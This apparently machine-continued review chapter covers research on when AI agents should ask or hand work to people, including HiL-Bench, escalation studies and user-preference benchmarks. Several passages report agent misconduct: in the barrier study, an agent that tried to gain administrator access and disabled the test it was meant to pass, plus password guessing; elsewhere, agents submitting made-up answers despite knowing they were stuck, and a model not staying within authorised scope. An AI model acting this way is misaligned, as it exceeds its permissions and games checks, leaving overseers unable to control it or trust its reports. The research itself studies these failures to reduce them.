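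In Shaikh's main simulation, each of 40 steps carried a penalty of 0.002, handing over to a larger model 0.15, and a wrong answer 1. The larger model was right 90% of the time. At the last step, the small model should hand over if its chance of success was below 0.75. At earlier steps the threshold was only 0.02 to 0.08, so it should hand over only if it was almost certain to fail. This policy handed over 40% of tasks and reached 96.0% accuracy. A rule that ignored the benefit of waiting handed over 68% and reached 93.4%, with a higher total penalty. But when the penalty for each step was ten times larger, the best policy was to hand over almost immediately. Continuing can also create extra work when an agent takes actions, since a person may have to undo them.

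Overconfidence did more damage than a poor choice of threshold. Shaikh altered the simulation so that 30% of the tasks the small model would fail looked like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%, even though the small model needed more help.

Most of this evidence comes from simulations that satisfy the theory's assumptions. Shaikh also ran one test with two Qwen models on 257 programming tasks, using a fixed threshold instead of the full policy. Handing over 37% of the tasks raised accuracy from 62.3% to 74.7%, while the two models together generated about as much text as the small model would have alone. This shows that stopping early can save computation, but it is weak evidence about interrupting people, who take longer to read unfinished work and may not be available.

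In the test, the larger model solved 81% of all the tasks, but only 56% of those the small model failed. Tasks that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, and the same applies when a person takes over, so *q* should be the success rate on the tasks that are handed over. An employee who gets 98% of ordinary bookings right might get only 90% of the awkward ones an agent passes on, which would lower the threshold from 0.93 to 0.85.

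### Inability, missing information and missing authority

An agent may need a person because it can't do the task well enough, because it lacks a fact, or because it doesn't have the authority to make the decision. The threshold rule doesn't distinguish between these reasons and treats every hand-over as a way to raise the chance of success.

| Reason | Example | What the person provides |
|---|---|---|
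| Inability | The agent keeps misreading a complicated fare table | The work itself |
| Missing information | Nothing shows which Portland the user means | An answer |
| Missing authority | The only seat left costs three times the usual fare | Permission or a decision |

Low confidence can mean that an agent lacks ability or information, but it doesn't show which. Confidence also doesn't indicate whether the agent has the authority to act. Suppose a support agent may issue refunds of up to $250, and a customer is owed $400. The agent has all the facts and a 99.9% chance of processing the refund correctly. Its confidence is above any threshold the rule could produce, but it should stop because the firm has reserved that decision for someone else.

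Operators should first check whether the agent is allowed to take an action, and apply the threshold only if it is. The firm could instead add a penalty for unauthorised actions to the calculation, and a large enough penalty would keep the agent within its limit in ordinary cases. But the agent would still exceed the limit whenever it estimated that the benefits outweighed the penalty, and the limit is meant to take that judgement away from it. Software outside the agent can enforce the permission check, as Replit's separation of its databases did after Lemkin's loss.

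An agent may also be unsure whether it has permission to act. Asking can resolve this, but only if it asks someone entitled to decide. For example, a colleague who knows how to issue a $400 refund may not have the authority to approve one.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) is a draft standard that requires a statement to the effect of "I should not decide this" to be distinguishable from silence, a timeout, a failure or low confidence. In one of its hypothetical examples, an agent proposes a credit for a customer that exceeds a policy limit, so it requests a review. The reviewer changes the amount to one that exceeds a second limit and needs another person's approval, which shows that people have limits to their authority too. Shahid, Suttie and Black work for Brightbeam AI, the company behind the standard.

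More capable models don't necessarily stay within such limits more reliably. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report that month citing The Wall Street Journal. Better calibration would not by itself fix this, since a model can accurately estimate its chance of success and still act outside its scope.

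### Human callers behind Meta's Muse

Meta's Muse, a personal agent, can telephone businesses to book a haircut, check stock or get a quote. In September 2026, Meta tried handing some of these calls to human contractors. The test covered half of Meta's employees, who could opt out, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent Muse*.

In Financial Express' *Why are Meta employees concerned about Muse's phone calls?*, an employee reported that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard an AI. This was one reason for the test. Even if an agent had every detail of the policy and spoke perfectly, the call would still fail, because the agent's *p* depends partly on how other people treat it.

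The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse* quotes internal posts in which a Meta vice-president said human callers could succeed on 95% to 98% of calls, compared with an unspecified "lower percentage" for the AI. Who should place a call also depends on the stakes and the price of a human caller. Suppose a successful haircut booking is worth $5, a failed one costs $5 in annoyance and delay, and a contractor costs $3 per call. If the contractor's chance of success, *q*, is 96%, the AI should place the call if its own chance is above 66%. For a call to dispute a $500 bill, where the value of success plus the loss from failure (*V* + *L*) might be $500, the threshold would be about 95%.

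Google's Duplex, an earlier system for telephone bookings, also relied on people. Shivam reports in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that in 2019 about a quarter of its calls started with a human caller, and that people had to intervene in 15% of the rest. People therefore took part in roughly 36% of all calls. Google had designed Duplex to recognise when it could not complete a call and signal an operator.

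Meta's hand-overs also raised a problem of authority, because a user who gives an agent account details for a call hasn't necessarily agreed to let a contractor hear them. Some employees objected to the risk of a leak. One of them found in the transcript of his call to his internet provider that the contractor had made a racist reference. The vice-president conceded that starting the test without proper disclosure "was a miss" and said that Meta had withdrawn the feature for now. Meta says it will release it only with proper disclosures.

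## Tests of whether agents ask at the right moment

Meta chose to send some of Muse's calls to people. In most work, the agent itself has to notice when it needs a person, often halfway through a task. In April 2026, Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI developers, released HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) to measure this ability.

### Tasks that require a question

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* from 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could usually complete. In the database tasks, an agent writes a query to answer a question posed in plain English. Human annotators then added three to five blockers to each task, 1,131 in total.

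| Kind of blocker | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | The user wants to count "quick pit stops" but doesn't say how quick |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | The user asks about "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently |
| Contradictory information | 22% | The user wants statistics on northern California schools but names southern ones |

Every blocker had to be realistic, matter to the result, fit naturally into the task, and have exactly one correct resolution. The resolution could not appear in anything the agent could read, follow from the answer to another blocker, or be easy to guess. An annotator couldn't simply leave out the number of times a program should retry, for example, because an experienced programmer might guess three.

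Agents discover most blockers only after they start working. For example, an agent might open a database and find seven columns of similar ratings and nothing to show which is the "overall" rating. To test whether exploration mattered, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks and a way to ask questions, but no access to the databases. It resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore.

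Agents ask questions through a tool called ask_human. The tool uses Llama 3.3 70B, an older language model, to compare each question with a register of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the prepared answer. Otherwise it returns only "irrelevant question".

The agents worked under three conditions: without the tool, with the tool, and with all the answers supplied at the start. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without the tool and at least one model did well with all the answers. The agents' near-total failure without the tool therefore results from how the tasks were chosen, and readers can infer little about agents from it.

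### Ask-F1

To score the questions, Trinh and colleagues combine two measures. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that target a registered blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. *Ask-F1* is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them with 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but only four of the 50 questions addressed a blocker, so its precision is 8%. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of precision and recall would give 44%, so an agent could score respectably by asking everything it could think of.

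Ask-F1 measures the questions but not the finished work, so Trinh and colleagues also report pass@3, which requires only one success in three runs.

### Success with and without the answers

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to decide whether to ask. The other models also did much worse when they had to decide. Every model did worst on programming.

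| Model | Database tasks, all answers supplied | Database tasks, agent decides | Programming tasks, all answers supplied | Programming tasks, agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble detecting gaps in programming tasks because they have learned so many common coding patterns. They fill a gap with a plausible default and continue. The meaning of a column in a company's database is less familiar, so models can more easily detect when it is missing.

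These drops make the agents' questioning look worse than it was, because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. Claude resolved 61% of the blockers in the database tasks. If a task had four blockers, each with an independent 61% chance of being resolved, an agent would resolve all four in 14% of runs. Given three runs per task, it would do so at least once on 36% of tasks, close to Claude's actual result of 39.3%. The calculation doesn't fit GPT-5.4, which resolved only 23% of the blockers but still passed 17.3% of the database tasks. That is far more than independent chances would produce, so GPT-5.4 probably asked well on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

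### Three patterns of failure

GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 mostly failed to notice that they needed to ask, which limits how much a tool for asking questions can help them. They asked between one and two questions per task, although a task had almost four blockers on average. When a user asked about mentorship badges, for example, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind.

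Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed more gaps but asked too broadly. On database tasks it averaged 6.6 questions, of which 36% targeted a blocker.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-Bench*, Scale AI's summary of the research, that this happened in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", meaning runs in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. But that figure comes from only 20 failed database runs in which Claude did not have the ask_human tool. With the tool, the figure was 40% (eight of 20 runs). Those eight runs show that an agent can recognise a problem and still not ask, but they are too few to show how common this is.

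Later results from Trinh and colleagues cast doubt on their view that these patterns are stable traits of each model family. Much of the GPT family's pattern disappeared with one new version. GPT-5.5 resolved 53% of all blockers, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4, and its Ask-F1, also 53%, was the highest of the ten models in their fullest table.

### Newer models and different instructions

Scores have since risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.7 led the public ranking for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in mid-2026, with a pass@3 of 27.7%. By late October, Scale Labs listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%, apparently on the same measure. Muse Wonder's score falls within the 75% to 89% range that the original models reached when given all the answers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) lists asking for clarification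 among the model's abilities.

Agents' questioning may have improved less than their scores. If each task had four independent blockers and agents made no other mistakes, raising the share of blockers resolved from 57% to 80% would raise pass@3 from 28% to 80%. The scores also appear to cover all 300 tasks, of which 200 are public, so developers could have trained their models on the public tasks or similar ones. Scale Labs tries to limit this by ranking a model only the first time its developer encounters the test prompts.

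An agent's instructions can matter as much as its model. HiL-Bench's official system prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks with their default instructions. OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5, had a pass@3 of 7%, and Anthropic's Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.7, had 3%. Both products had a built-in way to ask the user but seldom used it, in some cases because their software discouraged questions once coding had begun.

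The researchers then added a second question tool and detailed guidance on asking. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Codex responded most strongly to being told that it "MUST ask" and would otherwise fail, and its questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt. That wording had much less effect on Claude Code, which responded better to a rule against inferring missing requirements from the existing code. No single set of instructions was best for every agent, and some that helped one made another worse. A developer who changes the model or the software around it therefore has to retest how the agent asks questions.

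### Training a model to ask

Developers can also train the model itself to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues did this with Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. Ask-F1 was hard to use as the reward because it gives only one score at the end of a run. They instead rewarded each question separately:

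reward = 0.3 × (questions that target a blocker) − 0.1 × (irrelevant or repeated questions) + (share of blockers found)

With these numbers, in a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new blocker earns 0.3, plus 0.25 for the larger share found, while a useless question loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of finding a new blocker is above about 15%. A model that follows this incentive will sometimes interrupt the user with a question that has a five-in-six chance of being useless. That is reasonable if a wrong guess would waste a day's work, but not if it would only affect the wording of an error message.

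One version of the model was trained on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks. Elfeki and colleagues report that on 30 new tasks of the same kind, Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points for databases and 17 for programming, and the models completed more tasks. Each version also improved on the other kind of task, but by less.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve, and not just rules about databases or code. The transfer between the two kinds of task is encouraging, but it may have a simpler explanation. Both used the same question tool and always contained three to five blockers, so a model could improve on both by learning to expect several gaps in every task. Precision rose along with recall, so the model wasn't merely asking more questions. A test on tasks without blockers would help separate the two explanations.

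*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) tested whether a model trained to ask questions could apply that skill in a less similar setting, working as a customer-service agent with a simulated customer. The trained model completed more tasks than the same model without the training. The comparison covered 25 retail and 17 airline tasks, so it gives only a rough idea of how well the skill carries over.

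### Answers from a simulated person

HiL-Bench simulates the person with a language model that has a list of prepared answers. This makes the scores easy to reproduce, but some useful questions are counted as irrelevant. If an agent asks a sensible question that the list doesn't cover, its precision falls. The model also resolves at most one blocker per question, even if the question covers two. In a check against human judgements, the model wrongly rejected 9% of relevant questions.

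*SWE-Clar* (2026) allows a more natural conversation. A language model plays a client who knows the software's complete requirements, can confirm or correct the agent's interpretation, and can answer broad questions. Another model checks each reply for accuracy before the agent sees it. But the agent asks its questions before it starts building, and its instructions require it to clarify important details. *SWE-Clar* therefore measures how well agents gather requirements, whereas HiL-Bench also measures whether they notice a gap while they work.

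HiL-Bench's simulated person also answers immediately and never tires of questions, whereas real users may be busy. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, when it runs in Codex, can send a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it either makes a sensible assumption or waits, depending on the question. ask_human can't test this behaviour because it always replies immediately.

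### The cost of a question

Ask-F1 accounts for the burden on the user only through precision. On a task with four blockers, an agent that asks two questions and resolves two blockers has 100% precision and 50% recall. An agent that asks eight questions and resolves all four has 50% precision and 100% recall. Both have an Ask-F1 of 67%, but only the second can complete the task correctly, with four wasted questions. Most users would prefer the second agent if each question took them a minute, but someone who had to consult a lawyer before every answer might not.

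The measure also gives every blocker the same weight and ignores timing. A question about which customers to delete counts as much as one about the format of a log entry, and a question asked after hours of work on a wrong assumption counts as much as one asked at the start. An operator who knows how disruptive questions are and how much harm mistakes do can instead calculate the value of each question.

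Every HiL-Bench task needs several answers, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent asks needless questions when a request is already complete. Suppose 20 out of 100 requests contain blockers and an agent asks five questions on every request. If half of its 100 questions on those 20 requests are useful, its precision on a test containing only those requests will be 50%. Over all 100 requests, it will ask 500 questions, of which 50 are useful, so its precision will be 10%. The instruction that Codex "MUST ask" might lead to needless questions like these in daily use, but *HiL-Dynamics* didn't test it on complete requests.

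HiL-Bench's annotators excluded guessable facts, so a guess is almost always wrong. The benchmark therefore leaves out another common decision, which is judging whether a guess is good enough when, as often happens at work, the agent has a fairly good one.

Some newer studies focus more on unnecessary questions. *ClarEval* (2026) tested eleven coding agents with a score that penalises vague and redundant questions, and found that most could not clarify requests systematically. *CONTRA* (2026) compared ways of choosing questions for coding agents, and found that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often missed necessary questions. ClarifyGPT, an older method, writes several programs for the same request and asks about differences in how they behave, but it asked many unnecessary questions.

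*CONTRA*'s own method lists possible questions, then removes any that are irrelevant or that the user has already answered. After each answer, it chooses another question or stops. It had the best balance of precision and recall with all four agents in the comparison. This suggests that developers can reduce needless questions by adding a separate check, even if the model's initial questions are poor.

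### Recognising a barrier

Sometimes an agent needs a person to do something rather than supply a fact. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced faults into the environment where agents worked on 102 Python bug-fixing tasks. Some faults were persistent barriers that only someone outside could remove, such as a read-only disk. Others disappeared after a retry or two. The agents also attempted the tasks without faults, so the study can detect unnecessary hand-overs as well as missing ones. Eight models produced more than 19,000 runs of up to 80 steps.

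For each persistent barrier, Chen and colleagues specified the evidence that should convince an agent to stop. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to change a file in a folder owned by the system's administrator. By step five, its edit had failed, it had seen who owned the folder, and it had tried and failed to change the permissions. It then kept retrying, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the test it was supposed to make the program pass, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

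When barriers were persistent and agents had no special tool for escalation, they found the evidence in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and about a third of the runs continued to the limit. They could have stopped earlier, because the normal way to finish a task let them report that they had not verified their work.

Chen and colleagues then added a tool called escalate_to_human, along with instructions to use it for persistent problems.

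| Runs with a persistent barrier | Without the escalation tool | With the tool and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that continued to the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence | 3.9% | 0.7% |

Unsafe requests included guessing passwords and disabling tests. All the detected ones came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. That timing isn't very surprising, since the evidence usually came within the first eight steps and agents had little reason to try a workaround before then. The fall from 3.9% to 0.7% is better evidence that giving agents an acceptable way to stop makes them safer, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions.

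The tool also caused premature hand-overs in ten of about 1,600 runs across all models. In these ten runs, the agent escalated without having changed any code, although the fault was temporary and would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of them used GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the escalation tool, so Chen and colleagues added a rule-based monitor. When the run's record contained a pattern such as a failed edit, a folder owned by the administrator and a refused permission change, the monitor sent the agent a reminder to consider what it could still do, along with a partly completed ticket. On 102 new tasks, the agent escalated in 42.5% of runs with persistent barriers, up from 16.3%. After each escalation, a script removed the barrier and let the agent continue, and the share of bugs fixed rose from 7.6%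 to 21.8%. The success rate on tasks without a fault hardly changed, going from 50.3% to 49.0%.

About half of the escalated runs therefore ended in a successful repair, roughly the model's success rate without any barrier. A real operator would take longer than a script to restore access and might refuse.

### Whether the message lets a person take over

The person who receives an escalation has to understand the problem from the agent's message. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 tickets from runs with persistent barriers, without showing which model had written each one. It rated 74.1% sufficient for the recipient to act on immediately and the other 25.9% partly sufficient. For each model, multiplying the share of runs that produced a ticket by the share of tickets rated sufficient gives the share of runs that produced a sufficient ticket.

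| Model | Runs with a ticket | Tickets rated sufficient | Runs with a sufficient ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 92.1% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.8% | 87.4% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7% | 69.0% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 76.0% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.0% | 52.7% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9% | 59.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 49.4% | 72.4% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.7% | 86.9% | 17% |

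On average, agents produced a sufficient ticket in about 54% of the runs where they needed outside help. In some of the other runs, agents did stop, but without producing a sufficient ticket. The Qwen models usually ended their runs by reporting unverified work, so the user learned that something was wrong but wasn't asked to take a specific action.

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own tickets the highest score. It wasn't told which tickets it had written, but it may still have rated explanations in its own style higher. No engineer tried to continue the work from a ticket, so the study doesn't show how much time a sufficient ticket would save.

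Nearly all the tickets fully described the barrier, the help the agent requested and the condition for resuming work. But 35.7% left out part of the agent's progress, such as which changes it had saved or whether it had tested them. Someone who takes over without this information may repeat finished work or trust an untested repair.

The ticket form probably contributed to this omission. It had fields for the problem, evidence, attempted fixes, requested help and the condition for resuming, but none specifically for completed work. Chen and colleagues recommend that escalation tools ask for saved changes, unfinished work and the results of any tests.

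## Learning what an individual user wants

A user who answers an agent's question will have to answer it again next time unless the agent remembers the answer and applies it. Each question in HiL-Bench had one correct answer for all users, but the answers to many questions about everyday tasks depend on the user. If two colleagues ask for a Monday flight to Chicago, the 7 a.m. departure may suit only one of them.

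A tester therefore has to score each run against the preferences of the user who made the request and compare the results user by user. Suppose 80% of a travel service's customers want an aisle seat, 20% want a window seat, and the agent always books the aisle. Its overall success rate is 80%, but it fails the window customers on every trip. An agent that books the wrong seat on a random 20% of each customer's trips has the same overall success rate. The tester can distinguish the two agents by calculating the share of customers for whom each succeeds at least 90% of the time. Over many trips, that share is 80% for the first agent and zero for the second.

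### What a user model holds

A user model can hold several kinds of information, and each affects a different decision.

| Content | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | No flights before nine | Which result is correct |
| Standing permissions | May rebook a cancelled flight for up to $50 extra | What the agent may do without asking |
| Expertise | Understands fare rules but not visa rules | Which questions the user can answer |
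| Tolerance of interruption | Reads messages only at lunch | What a question costs and when to send it |
| Reliability of the user's information | Often gets hotel dates wrong by a day | When to check what the user says |

The last entry is the least familiar, because research on trust between people and machines has mostly studied whether people should trust the machine. *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) studies how much the machine should trust people. It separates an agent's belief that a person *can* do something from its belief that the person *will*. In the paper's experiment, 54 people worked with simple artificial agents to collect products in a simulated supermarket. Signs of a participant's ability, goodwill and integrity were all related to how trustworthy that participant was, but the participant's strategy and weighing of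 costs and benefits mattered more. An agent whose user has ignored three questions should therefore not conclude that the user is careless, since answering may not have been worth the user's time.

### How an agent builds and uses it

The simplest user model is an explicit profile, such as a settings page or a list of saved instructions. Users can read and correct it, but few people can list all their preferences in advance, and many forget to update the profile.

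An agent can also use what it remembers from earlier sessions. *VitaBench 2.0* compares two common designs. In one, the model writes notes about the user and edits them after each new batch of conversations and activity. In the other, the software stores every record and retrieves those most similar to the current request. With notes, the model can resolve a contradiction once, but detail is lost. Retrieval keeps the detail but may return an outdated record alongside its replacement. It may also miss relevant records on other subjects. For example, when the user asks for a flight, it may miss a message about taking the children to school at eight, which affects which flights are suitable.

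Choices and corrections are further evidence of what a user wants. A traveller who took a 7 a.m. flight may like mornings, or that may have been the only direct flight that day. A correction is more informative. If she pays $30 to move a 7 a.m. booking to 10 a.m., the later time is worth at least $30 to her. If she leaves the booking alone, she may be content or may not have looked at it yet.

A learned preference helps only if it is in the model's input when the agent chooses. The agent then has to decide whether the preference applies, and an instruction in the current request should normally override it. The model of the user also has to be updated as preferences appear, change, or lapse, and *VitaBench 2.0* includes all three cases.

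### Morning or evening flights

Suppose an agent booking a traveller's flights has to choose between morning and evening. A flight at the wrong time costs her $40, and answering a question costs her $5. By the rule for the value of a question, the agent should keep asking until its chance of being wrong falls below 5/40, or 12.5%.

At first the agent has no idea how often she prefers mornings, so it treats every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After *m* morning choices and *e* evening choices, the chance that she will want an evening flight next time is:

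(*e* + 1) / (*m* + *e* + 2)

| Her choices so far | Chance that a morning booking is wrong | Expected cost of guessing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $20.00 | Ask |
| 3 mornings | 20% | $8.00 | Ask |
| 6 mornings | 12.5% | $5.00 | Either |
| 7 mornings | 11.1% | $4.44 | Book a morning flight |
| 7 mornings, 1 evening | 20% | $8.00 | Ask |
| 14 mornings, 1 evening | 11.8% | $4.71 | Book a morning flight |

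If her first seven choices are all mornings, the agent can stop asking. If she chooses an evening once, it needs 14 morning choices before it can stop. If she prefers evenings a fifth of the time, the agent should never stop asking, because guessing would cost $8 per trip on average.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If a mistake costs $400 instead of $40, the agent needs 79 consistent choices instead of seven. If data on other travellers show that most people nearly always choose the same time of day, a prior that reflects this can reduce the seven to four. Asking once whether she always wants mornings costs $5, compared with $35 for asking before each of the first seven trips, but this works only if she describes her own habits accurately.

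Simple counting also adapts badly to change. Suppose she chooses seven mornings, then starts a new job and wants only evenings. The agent would need 56 evening choices before it could book an evening flight without asking. If it counted only her seven most recent choices, it would need seven. But a single unusual trip would make it ask again on each of the next seven trips.

### Preferences that emerge in conversation

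*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can discover preferences that users reveal gradually. It has more than 400 travel-planning scenarios, each covering some combination of flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. A simulated user starts with only a basic request. When the agent asks a relevant question, the user reveals a preference indirectly, for example by mentioning a packed schedule instead of asking for a direct flight. If the agent makes no progress for several turns, the user volunteers a preference.

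For each part of the trip, the agent had to choose among suitable, unsuitable and irrelevant options. GPT-4o did best, but it chose an option that met all the preferences only 36% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered 26% of the preferences by asking, the highest share of any model, but it chose a suitable option only 32% of the time, so it had trouble using preferences as well as finding them.

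Some of the agents' success came from guessing. When Qian and colleagues let agents submit several options and counted only the best one, GPT-4o's rate of suitable choices doubled to 73%, while the share of preferences it learned fell from 27% to 15%. This might be acceptable to someone who wants a shortlist, but an agent that has to buy one ticket can't rely on having several guesses. Longer conversations didn't reliably help, because many models repeated themselves or drifted off the subject. All these models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

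### Preferences scattered over months

Other tests measure how well a model uses a long history. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier ones. LongMemEval tests whether a model can recall information, keep track of updated facts and recognise unanswerable questions over as many as 500 sessions with an assistant. PersonaMem simulates conversations in which a user's preferences change, and leading models struggled with the changes even when the user had stated the preferences outright. In *PERMA* (2026), preferences build up and drift over a series of events, and the test also includes irrelevant material and varies how users write.

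*VitaBench 2.0* tests agents that also have to act. It has 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences in total, and its tasks cover deliveries, local services and travel. Agents must infer the preferences from old conversations and records of browsing, orders and reviews, many of which are irrelevant or misleading. Each agent attempted every task four times, either with the full history or with one of the two kinds of memory.

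| | Full history | Model's own notes | Retrieved records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, success rate | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, pass^4 | 33.7% | 25.9% | 29.9% |
| o4-mini, success rate | 21.0% | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| o4-mini, pass^4 | 4.7% | 7.3% | 9.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best results with the full history. Condensing the history removed details that were useful to the strongest models, but it helped several weaker ones, such as o4-mini, probably because they had trouble using the longer text. For both models in the table, retrieval had a slightly lower success rate than notes but a higher pass^4, likely because retrieval returns the same records on every run, while a model may write different notes each time.

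Better memory alone would not solve the problem, because even when given the users' true preferences, the two best families of models scored only 52.7% and 51.2%. Agents often chose popular or highly rated items over ones that suited the user. They did worse when they also had to notice a missing fact and ask for it or look it up. Claude models averaged 27.4% on these tasks, compared with 46.0% overall.

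Brown and colleagues looked more closely at how models use a user's history. They created 100 fictional people and wrote each one a messaging log and a calendar that reveal facts only indirectly. For example, pharmacy visits and co-payments might suggest an illness that no message names. Models answered 4,810 questions, three times each, with all of the relevant person's records in view.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6, average score | Claude Sonnet 4.6, pass^3 | Gemini 3 Flash, average score | Gemini 3 Flash, pass^3 |
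|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in one app | 94.8% | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Combine evidence from both apps | 86.0% | 59.1% | 74.7% | 39.8% |
| Track a fact that changed | 72.9% | 30.8% | 50.7% | 5.7% |
| Infer a motive, value or habit | 74.5% | 32.4% | 54.7% | 5.6% |
| Decide whether to act on a request | 64.2% | 4.8% | 54.6% | 3.0% |

Partial credit also contributes to the gap between the two measures, which Brown and colleagues interpret as inconsistency. The average score includes partial credit, while pass^3 requires full credit on all three runs. A model that leaves out the same detail every time could therefore have a high average and a pass^3 of zero. Omissions were common in the failures on changed facts. The model left out part of the current situation in 81% of them and described it wrongly in only 10%. One question concerned a person who had considered moving to an apartment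 but later decided to stay at home and install grab bars. The model identified the change of plan but left out two of the reasons for it.

Adding more irrelevant messages hardly affected the scores, so interpreting the evidence was harder for the models than finding it. Apart from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Brown and colleagues tested only cheaper models, and stronger ones would probably do better.

### Whether simulated users stand in for real ones

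The users in all these tests are artificial. Researchers have compared simulated users with real people mainly on τ-bench, where a language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. An agent using GPT-5.2 succeeded on 63.6% of runs with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

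The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real people. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15%, compared with 49%. Simulators tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers together at the start, and they rarely complained. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed one simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more realistic, but it resembled people less overall.

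Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that testing an agent with simulated customers can overstate or understate its success with people. They ran τ-bench's shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, and its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model simulated the customer. They then chose 18 tasks of varied difficulty to test with human participants. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulator, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had always failed with a simulator, it succeeded 31% of the time with people.

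The way the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the second result. They sorted tasks by the outcome of five simulated runs and used the same runs as the simulator's score. A task with a true success rate of 10% will fail all five runs 59% of the time, so even a perfect simulator would seem to underestimate success rates in the hardest group.

The study also shows that averages over all users can hide differences between groups. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of runs with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in this age group. The simulator also predicted results less accurately for AAVE speakers, so a developer who relied on it would probably miss the gap.

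A simulator that gives the wrong success rates can still be useful for comparing agents. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites SimulatorArena, a study in which simulators with detailed user profiles ranked assistants much as people did, though only for mathematics tutoring and document writing. But a simulator can rank agents correctly without representing any one person faithfully. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on apps, designs and other projects. SimulatorArena's simulator was best at ranking the agents, while the paper's own simulator was better at preserving each user's goals, constraints and manner. Tests of personalisation need a simulator that preserves these, because an agent can't satisfy a preference that the simulated user forgets or changes.

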